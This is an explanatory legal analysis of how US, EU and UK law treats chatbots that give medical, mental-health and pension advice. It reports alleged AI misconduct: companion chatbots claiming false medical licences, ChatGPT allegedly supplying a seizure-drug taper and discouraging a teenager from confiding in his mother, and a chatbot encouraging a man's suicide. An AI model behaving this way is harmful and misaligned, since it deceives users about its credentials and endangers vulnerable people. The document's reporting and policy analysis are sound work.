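Since 1 January 2026, another, narrower California law, AB 489, has applied the state's bans on false medical titles to companies that develop or deploy AI. It also bars AI systems and their advertising from using words that suggest a licensed human professional is giving the advice. Licensing boards enforce it, and each prohibited term counts as a separate violation.

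Winters argues that ChatGPT broke AB 489 by assessing his condition with a doctor's confidence. But his injury happened in July 2025, almost six months before the law took effect. And the law concerns whether users think a licensed human is advising them, and a confident tone does not show that they do when the product is openly a chatbot. A bare table of lamotrigine doses would probably comply with AB 489, although it may be the most dangerous part of the conversation.

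Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI, a site where users talk to invented characters, is almost the reverse. The state sued the company in May 2026 after a task force that began work in February found chatbots posing as licensed professionals. A false medical licence number is a key part of the state's evidence. *Multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) describes a similar test by the news organisation Spotlight PA. On each of ten popular companion and role-playing chatbot sites, a reporter chose a doctor character, or wrote a description of one if the site had none. The reporter then listed invented symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) claimed to have a Pennsylvania licence and gave a false number.

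The test shows that the safeguards on those sites failed, but not how often a patient would be deceived. The reporter asked for the licence numbers and had created some of the doctor characters. Someone who writes "you are a cardiologist" knows that the cardiologist is made up. People who pick a ready-made character may know it too, and Character.AI displays notices that its characters are fictional. The state would presumably answer that a specific licence number undoes a general notice, since licence numbers exist so that patients can trust a stranger.

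A company can program a chatbot never to claim a licence without making it much less useful. Preventing every answer that resembles a doctor's decision is far harder, because the answers to so many ordinary health questions come close to one. Illinois and some other states have gone further and banned AI therapy.

### Consumer law and product liability

As in Virginia's suit over Grok, consumer law, including Section 5, applies to the taper answer mainly through the company's promises, here about the reliability of its health answers. Winters makes a similar argument under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Because "unlawful" covers breaches of almost any other law, his complaint also presents the alleged unlicensed practice as unfair competition.

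To bring this claim, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property through the practice, and compensation for physical injury is not available. The loss requirement probably explains why Winters stresses that he gave valuable personal data in exchange for using ChatGPT. The claim is better suited to seeking an order that would change the product for everyone, which he also wants.

Product liability is the more natural route to compensation for an injury. Winters alleges that the design was defective because it put engagement ahead of safety and lacked hard stops for dangerous medical conversations. He also alleges that OpenAI failed to warn users properly. Wan's parents claim negligence, defective design and wrongful death.

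OpenAI's best precedent may be *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people became critically ill after relying on a reference book to identify edible wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But the court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because they are highly technical tools. A taper schedule that software calculates for one patient looks more like a chart than a book. OpenAI also trained the model that produced the schedule, whereas the publisher had not written the mushroom guide.

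Causation will be hard to prove in all three cases. Wan refused the blood test, and a jury could decide that she was partly responsible. Her parents can reply that ChatGPT encouraged her to refuse. They will also need medical evidence that a slower or supervised reduction, or no reduction, would have saved her.

In Europe, an injured user may soon find it easier to prove a claim. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, a court must presume that a product was defective if the claimant shows that it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm. This resembles the California presumption of carelessness. If a device regulator had already brought a case against a company for selling an uncertified dosing tool, that case could therefore establish much of what the claimant must prove.

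### What a disclaimer can do

OpenAI's main reply, that ChatGPT does not replace medical care, has a different value under each of these rules.

| Rule | What matters | Effect of "this is not medical advice" |
|---|---|---|
| US device law | The use the company intends | Helps, unless advertising or design points the other way |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | The purpose in labels, instructions and sales material | Helps, unless the sales material promises medical use |
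| California licensing law | Whether someone diagnoses, treats or prescribes | Helps little, especially if the answer recommends stopping a prescribed drug |
| AB 489 | Whether words suggest a licensed human | Helps, unless the chatbot also claims a licence |
| Consumer law | The overall impression on a reasonable consumer | Helps if users notice it and it does not contradict the main claim |
| Product liability, warnings | Whether users learned of the danger | Helps if it is specific and comes in time |
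| Product liability, design | Whether the product was safe enough | Helps little |

This pattern arises because device law sorts products before anyone uses them, and so has to rely largely on what the manufacturer declares, whereas licensing law and design liability deal with what reached the patient. The patient got a dosing schedule, regardless of the small print. According to the recitals of the EU's new liability directive, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company cannot contract out of its liability to injured people.

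The timing of a reminder to seek medical care also matters, since one given in the first week probably does little for someone who reports a blackout in the fourth. Winters alleges that in October 2024 ChatGPT answered a question about numbness in his thigh by advising him to consult a healthcare provider, and that such reminders became rarer as the conversations grew longer. Researchers have also found medical disclaimers becoming less common from one generation of models to the next.

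An answer could therefore fit all the rules reasonably well. It would explain that stopping lamotrigine suddenly can cause seizures, that doctors usually lower the dose in steps, and that the prescriber needs to decide whether and how fast to do so. If the user had already cut the dose and reported confusion or lost time, it would tell her to get urgent care. Negligence law encourages that advice, and licensing law does not conflict with it, because sending someone to a doctor is hardly practising medicine in the doctor's place, even though it involves judging symptoms. People who cannot see a doctor would still have no schedule for lowering the dose.

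### Utah's supervised prescribing

Utah has tried to deal with that problem by letting AI do part of a doctor's job under supervision. A state office can suspend or relax some of Utah's own rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. In the state's first prescribing pilot, which began around the start of 2026, an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and the list excludes painkillers with a risk of abuse and drugs for attention disorders.

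A second pilot goes further and allows new prescriptions. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) that an AI from Nolla Health began prescribing for acne on 5 October. It can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. A physician approves each of the first 100 prescriptions before the patient gets it, reviews the next 400 afterwards, and then checks a weekly sample.

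These systems are allowed to do what Wan's parents accuse ChatGPT of doing without permission, but the decisions are much safer. A renewal continues a treatment that a doctor has already chosen, and a mistake with an acne cream is rarely fatal. Stopping a seizure medicine reverses a doctor's decision and can be fatal. The staged review is also better at catching common mistakes than rare ones. If none of the first 500 patients was seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or one patient in 170. That might be tolerable for acne, where serious harm is already unlikely, but not for epilepsy.

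Utah can relax only its own law. Its permission does not bind the FDA, which could still decide that a prescribing system is a medical device.

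## A reply to a distressed teenager

A 15-year-old in California writes to a chatbot: "I keep thinking about killing myself. Please don't tell my mom." A bare refusal could break the law in California or New York, because both states require companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to a crisis service. In the fake nude and epilepsy drug cases, by contrast, the company could satisfy every rule by refusing to answer.

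Suppose the reply has five parts. The chatbot states that it is an AI, gives the number of a crisis line, suggests a breathing exercise and promises to check in the next day, and the company alerts a parent. The table shows how nine regimes treat each part. A dash means the regime has no specific rule on that part, so the company may include it or leave it out.

| Regime | AI notice | Crisis line | Breathing exercise | Next-day check-in | Alert to a parent |
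|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 (California) | Requires | Requires | – | – | – |
| Adam's Law (California, from July 2027) | Requires | Requires | Allows, short of treatment | Allows, but no push notification unless a parent agrees | Requires this or a direct link to a crisis line, if the danger is imminent |
| Companion law (New York) | Requires | Requires | – | – | – |
| Law on minors (New York, from January 2027) | Forbids posing as human | – | Forbids a therapist's role | Forbids | – |
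| Therapy ban (Illinois) | – | – | Forbids as therapy | Forbids as therapy | – |
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (US) | – | – | – | – | – |
| AI Act (EU) | Requires, unless obvious | – | – | – | – |
| GDPR (EU) | – | Needs a legal ground | Needs a legal ground | Needs a legal ground | Needs a legal ground |
| Medical Device Regulation (EU) | – | – | Needs certification if the purpose is medical | Same | Same |

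The federal children's privacy law does not apply to teenagers because it protects only children under 13. For a 12-year-old, it would normally require the company to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data, except for contact details needed to protect the child's safety.

### California and New York

California's SB 243 has applied since January 2026. According to its text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*, 2025), a company may not offer a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicidal content. The protocol must include the crisis referral. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, suggest a break at least every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexual content. Anyone injured by a breach can sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per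 violation.

New York's companion law came into force two months earlier. It requires "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts and a referral to a service such as the 988 hotline, according to the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025). The company must also tell the user at the start of a conversation and every three hours that they are not talking to a human. Users cannot sue, but the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, according to the law firm Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

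Both states have since passed stricter rules for minors. California's is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents blame ChatGPT for his suicide. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a legislation tracker's copy of the statute, most of its duties start on 1 July 2027. By default, a chatbot must then keep no memory of earlier conversations with a child, send no push notifications, and limit a child to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The one-hour limit has no exception for a conversation about suicide, so a company will need a way to end the session without abandoning the child.

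Adam's Law also seems to leave a six-month gap. It deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, and under California's usual timetable the deletion takes effect in January 2027, but the replacements don't take effect until July. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) reports an industry group's complaint that the two laws overlapped, which may explain the deletion. The crisis referral survives and applies to users of all ages, but the break reminders for minors would lapse.

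New York's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers far more products than its 2025 law. It applies to any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, unless the system is limited to a narrow purpose such as customer service. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve features that a company may not offer to minors, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. These include using information about a user's mental health from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours before, and asking about the user's emotions unprompted. A message the next morning asking whether the teenager feels any better would probably breach both prohibitions.

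California treats the same check-in more leniently. Its ban on memory exempts information needed for the child's safety, so the chatbot could ask how things are when the teenager next opens the app. But it could not urge the teenager to keep coming back, because Adam's Law also requires reasonable measures to prevent that.

Some evidence supports following up after a crisis. In a trial that Jerome Motto and Alan Bostrom published in 2001, hospital staff sent short, friendly letters to patients who had refused further treatment after a suicidal or depressive crisis. Their suicide rate over the first two years was lower than a comparison group's. Later trials of similar contact have had mixed results, and none of this shows that a message from a chatbot would help. New York has already ruled out such messages for minors, though no one yet knows whether they would help.

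### Support and the ban on therapy

How many states ban AI therapy depends on what counts as a ban. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count at least eight laws on mental health chatbots, but their list includes Utah, which allows such chatbots and regulates them. The summaries in Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, show how much the laws differ:

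- Illinois bans offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation.
- Nevada bans AI providers from presenting a system as a therapist, and from offering one "specifically programmed" to do a therapist's work.
- Tennessee bans advertising an AI system as a qualified mental health professional.

California's legislature passed a ban on AI psychotherapy in 2026, but the governor vetoed it. Ibarra (2026) reports in *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice* that state senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, wanted to let AI help clinicians but not practise psychotherapy.

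None of these laws stops a chatbot from giving a crisis number. It is less clear whether they allow the breathing exercise. Illinois defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health, but it exempts self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy. An exercise that anyone could find in a leaflet probably fits the exemption. A course of exercises that the chatbot adjusts to the teenager's symptoms over several weeks looks much more like treatment. In Nevada, a company can argue that it did not specifically program a general-purpose model for therapy. That argument is weaker if the company has carefully trained the model on crisis conversations, which is a sensible way to comply with the companion laws.

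The duty to help and the ban on therapy are not in true conflict here, because a company can meet both with one reply. That reply says the chatbot is an AI, gives the crisis line, encourages the teenager to talk to an adult they trust and perhaps offers a general exercise.

Connecticut comes closer to a conflict. Tobey and colleagues report that its law, which takes effect in 2027, forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if the company can reasonably foresee that it is capable of "offering mental health services", with narrow exceptions. The ban depends on what the chatbot could do, and a general-purpose model can talk someone through a panic attack. Connecticut also requires the crisis protocol, as do all twelve companion laws in their comparison. Oregon also requires "additional intervention", based on clinical best practice, if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral.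 A company could meet Oregon's rule by passing the user to a trained person, and Connecticut's by excluding minors, since neither state requires it to serve them. Companies can therefore comply with these laws, but in Connecticut that may mean not offering teenagers a companion chatbot at all.

The new rules also make a warm reply risky. New York forbids "emotional appeals" to minors and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings, so "I'm really worried about you" may be unlawful. Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, as saying that the New York law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A cautious company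 will make its chatbot's replies impersonal, and some teenagers will stop reading them.

Legislators have reasons to distrust warmth, though. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, describes a Belgian man whom a chatbot encouraged to kill himself and join it in heaven. He argues that the EU's AI Act is unlikely to prevent harm that builds up over weeks of seemingly trivial conversations, and that telling people they are talking to a machine does not stop them from becoming attached to it. Some research suggests that such labels make users trust the system more. If he is right, the AI notice may protect the teenager less than any other part of the reply, although it is the part that the most regimes require.

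### Watching for risk and keeping a secret

A company can refer suicidal users to a crisis line only if its software examines every user's messages to find the few who are in danger. SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts, and the law firm ZwillGen takes this to mean that keyword filtering will not be enough.

Two other rules restrict AI that detects emotions, but neither covers a general chatbot that infers despair from typed words. Illinois bars clinicians from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states", but that rule binds only licensed professionals, and the company behind the chatbot is not one. The AI Act lists emotion recognition systems as high-risk and bans most of them in schools and workplaces, but its definition covers only systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A system that infers despair from a trembling voice would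 probably be covered.

Neither SB 243 nor New York's 2025 law requires companies to alert a parent when they detect danger. An early version of Adam's Law would have made companies notify parents within 12 hours by default if a child with a linked account faced a substantial risk of harm. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that companies will have to alert parents, but the law's final text gives them a choice. When there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, the company must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or both. It must not notify the parent if that could put the child at risk of serious harm, for instance because the parent is violent, and it must tell the child about any alert.

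The company no longer has a choice if it knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations. It must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. Neither state requires the company to call the police.

Human therapists face a similar question. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient threatens. Two years later, in *Bellah v. Greenspan*, a California appeals court declined to extend this duty to warning the parents of a suicidal patient, partly to protect confidentiality. A therapist must still take reasonable care to prevent a suicide. Therapists know their patients, though, while an AI company may know only a user's email address and what the user has typed.

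An alert is harder to justify under the GDPR, because it shares health data about someone who has asked the company not to. The regulation lets a company use such data to protect someone's life only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent. Whether a 15-year-old is legally unable to consent depends partly on national law. It is safer to ask for explicit consent when parent and child link their accounts, although the teenager can withdraw it later.

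The duties still don't truly conflict, because any regime in the table that requires an alert also allows an alternative while the teenager is in danger. A company could offer the direct crisis line everywhere and alert parents only where it has explained this in advance. That explanation also protects it under consumer law, since a company that promises private conversations and then contacts a parent may have misled the child. A practical problem remains, because a teenager who knows that a parent may be alerted may hide the danger, and the chatbot then wouldn't know to refer them to help.

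### Checking age with little data

Under SB 243, a company has extra duties only if it knows the user is a minor, so a company that never asks users their age has fewer duties. Several newer laws also apply when the company has reason to know. Colorado and Georgia also require commercially reasonable methods of estimating age, although Georgia's duty depends on the risk of sexual content. The teenager in this example could settle the question by mentioning their age, but many teenagers will not.

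From 2027, California will let companies either use an age bracket that the phone's operating system or app store passes on, or treat everyone as a child. The second option needs no age data, but adults who do not prove their age would get the children's settings, including the two-hour daily limit. This option is hardly realistic for a company that sells subscriptions to heavy users.

New York will require companies to check age before they give anyone the features that the law bans for minors. They cannot rely only on a user's claim to be an adult. They must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without a government identity document or keep the user anonymous to the company. They must delete the age data immediately after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it.

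Under the GDPR, if a company relies on consent, a child under 16 needs a parent's permission to use an online service, though countries can lower that age to as low as 13. A 15-year-old can therefore consent in Belgium, where the age is 13, but not in Germany, where it is 16. Asking a parent first would defeat the purpose for a teenager who does not want the parent to know. The GDPR's recitals exempt preventive and counselling services offered directly to a child from this rule, but a general-purpose chatbot may not count as one.

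Data minimisation, the principle that a company should collect no more personal data than it needs, allows age checks but favours those that reveal only an age bracket. The European Commission published a prototype app in July 2025 that lets people prove they are over 18 without revealing who they are, and similar methods could work for other ages. A company can therefore check ages without collecting more data than it needs, but this depends on the method. Estimating age from the way someone writes avoids identity documents, but it requires analysing their conversations and will misclassify some people. An adult mistaken for a child may then have to provide a selfie or an identity document.

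### What companies do for minors

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. A parent and a teenager can link their accounts, and the parent can then switch off memory or set hours when the chatbot is unavailable. When OpenAI's systems detect a possible risk of self-harm, a small team of people reviews the conversation and alerts the parent if it finds signs of acute distress. Parents get no alert if their account is not linked to the teenager's. The company also said it might contact the authorities if it could not reach a parent and the danger was imminent. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages from their behaviour and account details, and it supported Adam's Law.

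Other companies have limited access instead. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, and Meta announced in January 2026 that it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters. Anthropic's terms require users of its Claude app to be adults. Google, by contrast, lets teenagers use Gemini with extra safeguards. All of these policies predate the 2027 rules, and the first two followed lawsuits over the deaths of children.

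### The wrongful-death suits

The first prominent case concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who died in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead. The judge declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and held that the app was a product for claims about its design. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states, including Colorado, so no jury will decide her case. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that the Colorado family's daughter, Juliana, began using chatbots at 13 and died within a year.

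Adam Raine was 16 when he died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his mother and discussed suicide methods with him. They say that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms by getting round the safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* still described the family's account as an allegation when New York's Assembly passed its bill in 2026.

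OpenAI's defence, if accurate, shows the limits of the referral duty. A chatbot could give a teenager the crisis number a hundred times and still help him towards suicide between those referrals. SB 243 partly addresses this by also requiring a protocol to prevent suicidal content, but it does not specify how well the protocol must work. The Raines' claims of defective design and negligence would let a jury judge the whole conversation.

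Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides, including that of a 17-year-old. According to Levy, eight states also sued the company in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults. Their suit, like Virginia's over Grok, relies on consumer protection law, so the states do not have to show that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

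## A pension or investment answer in the United Kingdom

Helen is 58 and has £140,000 in a pension from an old job. She asks a chatbot whether she should move it. The chatbot could explain that combining pensions can reduce charges, that people sometimes lose valuable rights when they leave an older scheme, and that Pension Wise, a free government-backed service, offers guidance to people over 50. Or it could name a provider and a fund and tell her, "Helen, you have no mortgage and seven years until you retire, so move the money into this personal pension and choose its global share fund."

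No law requires the chatbot to answer at all. If it gives the second answer and Helen loses money, there is a gap in the law because she may recover nothing under consumer law, contract law, negligence or data protection law, although each comes close to covering her loss.

In a study for Lloyds Banking Group, over half of UK adults, about 28.8 million people, had used AI for financial advice in the past year (Gerace, 2025). This figure is only a rough guide to how many people ask questions like Helen's, because "financial advice" can mean anything from budgeting to pensions, and Lloyds competes with chatbots to answer these questions.

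### Where regulated advice begins

Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a business that carries on a regulated financial activity in the UK needs authorisation, usually from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Acting without it is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. According to *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in consumer finance that the FCA's board commissioned, the law applies to what a firm does, whatever technology it uses. Regulated advice is a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances. Guidance gives information or narrows the options without making a personal recommendation. Helen's first answer is guidance, and her second has every feature of advice.

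The legal definition of advice depends partly on whether a firm is licensed. Since 2018, the personal recommendation test has applied to most licensed firms. Everyone else still comes under an older, wider definition, which covers advice to an investor on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment. On paper, an answer could therefore count as advice from an unlicensed chatbot company but not from a bank.

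The FCA nevertheless places general-purpose chatbots outside its remit, while tools built to give financial advice would probably fall inside it, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). The lawyer Gareth Fatchett disputes this, arguing in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026) that the FCA's conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny". The statute gives him some support, because its test is whether a business gives advice, and it does not mention what the tool was built for. The medium is also largely irrelevant under the FCA's own guidance. A chatbot company could reply that it sells access to a general tool, never presents itself as an adviser and did not steer Helen towards her pension. That reply would be much weaker if the pension provider paid the company for the recommendation, since separate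 rules restrict unlicensed businesses from promoting investments.

Parliament has prevented one of the worst outcomes by requiring pension schemes to check that members have taken advice from an authorised adviser before they give up guaranteed benefits worth more than £30,000. A chatbot's answer does not count as that advice. Helen's pension has no such guarantees, so she can move it based only on the chatbot's answer.

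### Targeted support

Since 6 April 2026, the FCA's *PS25/22* (2025) has allowed firms with a special permission to offer "targeted support", a category between guidance and full advice. Targeted support means suggestions designed for groups of people with common characteristics. Helen's pension company could tell her that people of her age who keep their whole pension in cash may want to consider a particular ready-made fund. It would not have to examine her mortgage, savings and plans, as an adviser would, but it could not present the suggestion as tailored to her.

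The FCA estimates that the markets for advice and guidance leave around 23 million people underserved. At least 18 million people are expected to use targeted support within a decade, according to an estimate in *FCA's targeted support rules effective from April 2026* (Baxter, 2025). Only 19 firms were using the FCA's service for prospective applicants in January, according to *'Slow start' expected for targeted support as rules go live* (Panayi, 2026).

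The new category doesn't help people who ask a general-purpose chatbot, because the chatbot's maker has no permission and, in the FCA's view, needs none. Licensed firms told Mills that they cannot offer help as personal as unregulated AI platforms can. So the company with the fewest duties towards Helen may give her the most personal answer.

### What an adviser's client has

A licensed adviser owes the client a duty of care and carries insurance against claims, as PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026) points out. Most other protections come from the FCA's rules and two bodies that exist to put mistakes right.

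| Protection | Client of an authorised adviser | User of a general-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability rules | The adviser must check that the recommendation fits the client, who can sue over a breach | None |
| Consumer Duty | The firm must act to deliver good outcomes | None |
| Financial Ombudsman Service | Decides complaints free of charge and can award over £400,000 | No access |
| Financial Services Compensation Scheme | Pays up to £85,000 for bad investment advice if the firm has failed | No access |
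| Insurance | The firm must have it | No requirement |

Clients cannot sue for a breach of the Consumer Duty itself, but the FCA can enforce it and the ombudsman takes it into account. For someone with Helen's savings, the ombudsman is probably the most valuable protection in the table, since a court case over a £20,000 loss could cost more than it recovers.

These protections depend on who runs the chatbot. If Helen's pension company built an assistant on the same model and it gave her the same recommendation, the company would be answerable, because the FCA holds firms responsible for AI they buy from others. Users seem not to know this. EconoTimes reports that in an FCA-commissioned survey of 5,026 consumers, only 40% correctly answered that there was no formal route to redress for investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool. In an FCA survey of 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who invested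 or were thinking about it, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated.

### Consumer law, contract and negligence

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces the ban on unfair trading in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, according to the DRCF, a forum of four UK regulators. The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first. As with the epilepsy drug, its case would depend mainly on what the company had promised, so the CMA would find it hard to pursue a maker that promised nothing and warned of mistakes.

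Such a warning helps a business but does not remove its responsibility to customers, according to Osborne Clarke's *Generative AI-powered chatbots* (2023), which describes the older rules. But the law firm was writing about businesses that use chatbots to deal with their own customers, whereas Helen bought a subscription from the chatbot company and her pension from another firm. A consumer's personal right to undo a contract or claim damages after a misleading practice is generally against the trader who sold the product, and the pension provider misled nobody. The CMA can make companies compensate consumers, but it picks cases for their wider importance and does not resolve individual complaints.

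If Helen pays for the chatbot, she can argue that the company failed to provide its service with the reasonable care and skill that the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires. The company would answer that a general subscription does not include a promise of sound pension advice. If she uses the free version, her contractual rights are much weaker.

Helen's remaining option is a negligence claim. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), the House of Lords accepted that a person who gives careless advice can owe damages for purely financial loss if they took responsibility for the advice. The bank in that case still won because it had given its opinion "without responsibility". Chatbot companies' terms contain similar language. A court can disregard a disclaimer that is unfair to a consumer, so Helen would have some chance of success, but she would have to pay lawyers without knowing whether she would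 win.

### What data protection can remedy

Helen's age, mortgage and pension are personal data, so the UK GDPR, Britain's version of the EU regulation, applies to the conversation. If her pension details were passed to an investment salesman without a legal ground, she could complain to the Information Commissioner and claim compensation.

Bad advice is not in itself a breach of the UK GDPR. If the chatbot confused Helen's age with someone else's and recommended a fund on that basis, she could argue that the company had processed inaccurate data about her. If the chatbot had every fact about her right but was wrong about the new pension's charges, the mistake would not concern her personal data, and the UK GDPR would give her no remedy for it.

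The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 revised the rules on automated decisions, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, but those rules don't fill the gap either, because Helen makes the decision herself. It would be harder to say whether they apply if an AI agent moved the pension for her.

### The AWO analysis

The law firm AWO worked through four invented cases for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies AI and data. They involved a wellbeing assistant that misses a user's worsening mental health, a legal assistant that gives wrong advice on housing or benefits claims, a companion that gradually draws a user towards intolerant politics, and a personal assistant that manages someone's purchases and investments badly. The institute's Smakman (2025) writes in *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* that an effective route to redress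 was difficult to find in all four cases.

Some of the reasons apply to Helen. The UK has no AI-specific law, so protection comes from general and sector rules that leave gaps. Her data rights would entitle her to general information about how the company uses her data, but not to an explanation of why the chatbot recommended that fund, which is the evidence she would need. To win a negligence claim, she would have to show that the company fell below the expected standard of care, and nobody has established what that standard is for a chatbot that invents a fact. People who trust an assistant may also never notice its mistake.

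Smakman's other main point is that the stronger protections apply in full once a product crosses a threshold and not at all below it. Her example is medical device law, which doesn't cover a wellbeing assistant if its maker declares no medical purpose. The problem is at least as serious in finance. If the FCA decided that a chatbot gives regulated advice, its maker would need authorisation and would become subject to the suitability rules, the Consumer Duty, the ombudsman and the compensation scheme more or less at once. This gives the regulator a reason to be slow to find that anyone has crossed the threshold, which may be part of why chatbot users have none of these protections.

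Two summaries of the study quote different conclusions. MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025) quotes "no meaningful protection", while Wiggin's *Advanced AI Assistants* quotes "insufficient protection". The milder wording is easier to defend, because the study did find some protection, though it called the fit awkward. The study's cases are hypothetical, so they show how lawyers expect the rules to work, but not how often people lose money or how a judge would treat the first good claim. Legal regulators see a similar gap in their own field. The Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* acknowledges that consumer and data protection law "may apply in theory" to AI legal advice but was not designed for it.

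### How good the answers are

How much the gap matters depends partly on how often chatbots get money questions wrong. In November 2025 the consumer group Which? published a test of six AI tools on 40 questions about money, legal rights, travel and other subjects. Overall scores ran from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity, with ChatGPT at 64%. One question deliberately misstated the annual ISA allowance, asking how to invest £25,000 when the limit on these tax-free accounts is £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot missed the error and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the tax rules.

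Academic tests have produced better results. Paweł Niszczota and Sami Abbas found in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 99% on a standard financial literacy test, up from about 65% for its predecessor. In the same year, Christian Fieberg, Lars Hornuf and David Streich had GPT-4 build portfolios for hypothetical investors. The portfolios reflected each investor's tolerance for risk and would have performed about as well as a professionally managed benchmark, after adjusting for risk. However, they were weighted towards American shares and took little account of how long the person planned to invest.

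Companies have replaced all of these models, and current ones are very probably better, so the scores are poor evidence of what Helen would be told today. The difference between the tests is more useful. The academics gave the model all the information it needed, while Which? gave it questions from a mistaken customer. Pension questions tend to be more like those from Which?. Some old schemes let members take more than the usual quarter of their savings tax-free, and a member who doesn't know this will not mention it. A good adviser would ask for the scheme documents before recommending a move. A chatbot could ask too, and whether it does may matter more than its quiz score.

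### Whether to license chatbots

Regulators have so far relied on warnings rather than licences. In October 2026 the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, asked AI companies for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" but set no deadline (Grice, 2026, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*). A clear disclaimer would correct the false belief that chatbots are regulated, but under *Hedley Byrne* it could weaken the user's negligence claim. In November the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The four regulators in the DRCF agree that existing law applies to AI agents, according to Ashurst's *exploring risk and regulatory remits in the emerging landscape of agentic AI*.

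Members of the House of Lords challenged this approach, pressing the FCA on whether to bring ChatGPT within its rules, according to *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT* (Hughes, 2026). Mills wanted the FCA to start with evidence, and recommended a review of general-purpose models within three to six months of his July report, so by early January 2027 at the latest. In September the FCA was considering such a review, according to *FCA weighs AI challenge as ChatGPT reshapes insurance distribution* (Hughes, 2026).

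The best argument against licensing is its effect on people who now get no advice. Only about 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice, by Mills's figures, and an adviser's fee makes little sense for someone with a small pension. If personal answers required a licence, many companies would probably make their chatbots refuse to give them, which would be lawful and cheap. Helen would then decide alone, or with help from a brother-in-law or a stranger on social media. For most users, the chatbot should be compared with those alternatives, and one that states the pension tax rules correctly may well be better. Licensing would also be hard to confine to pensions. Mills notes that the boundary problem extends to mortgages and debt, so a company could need permission for its chatbot to tell someone whether to clear a credit card before saving.

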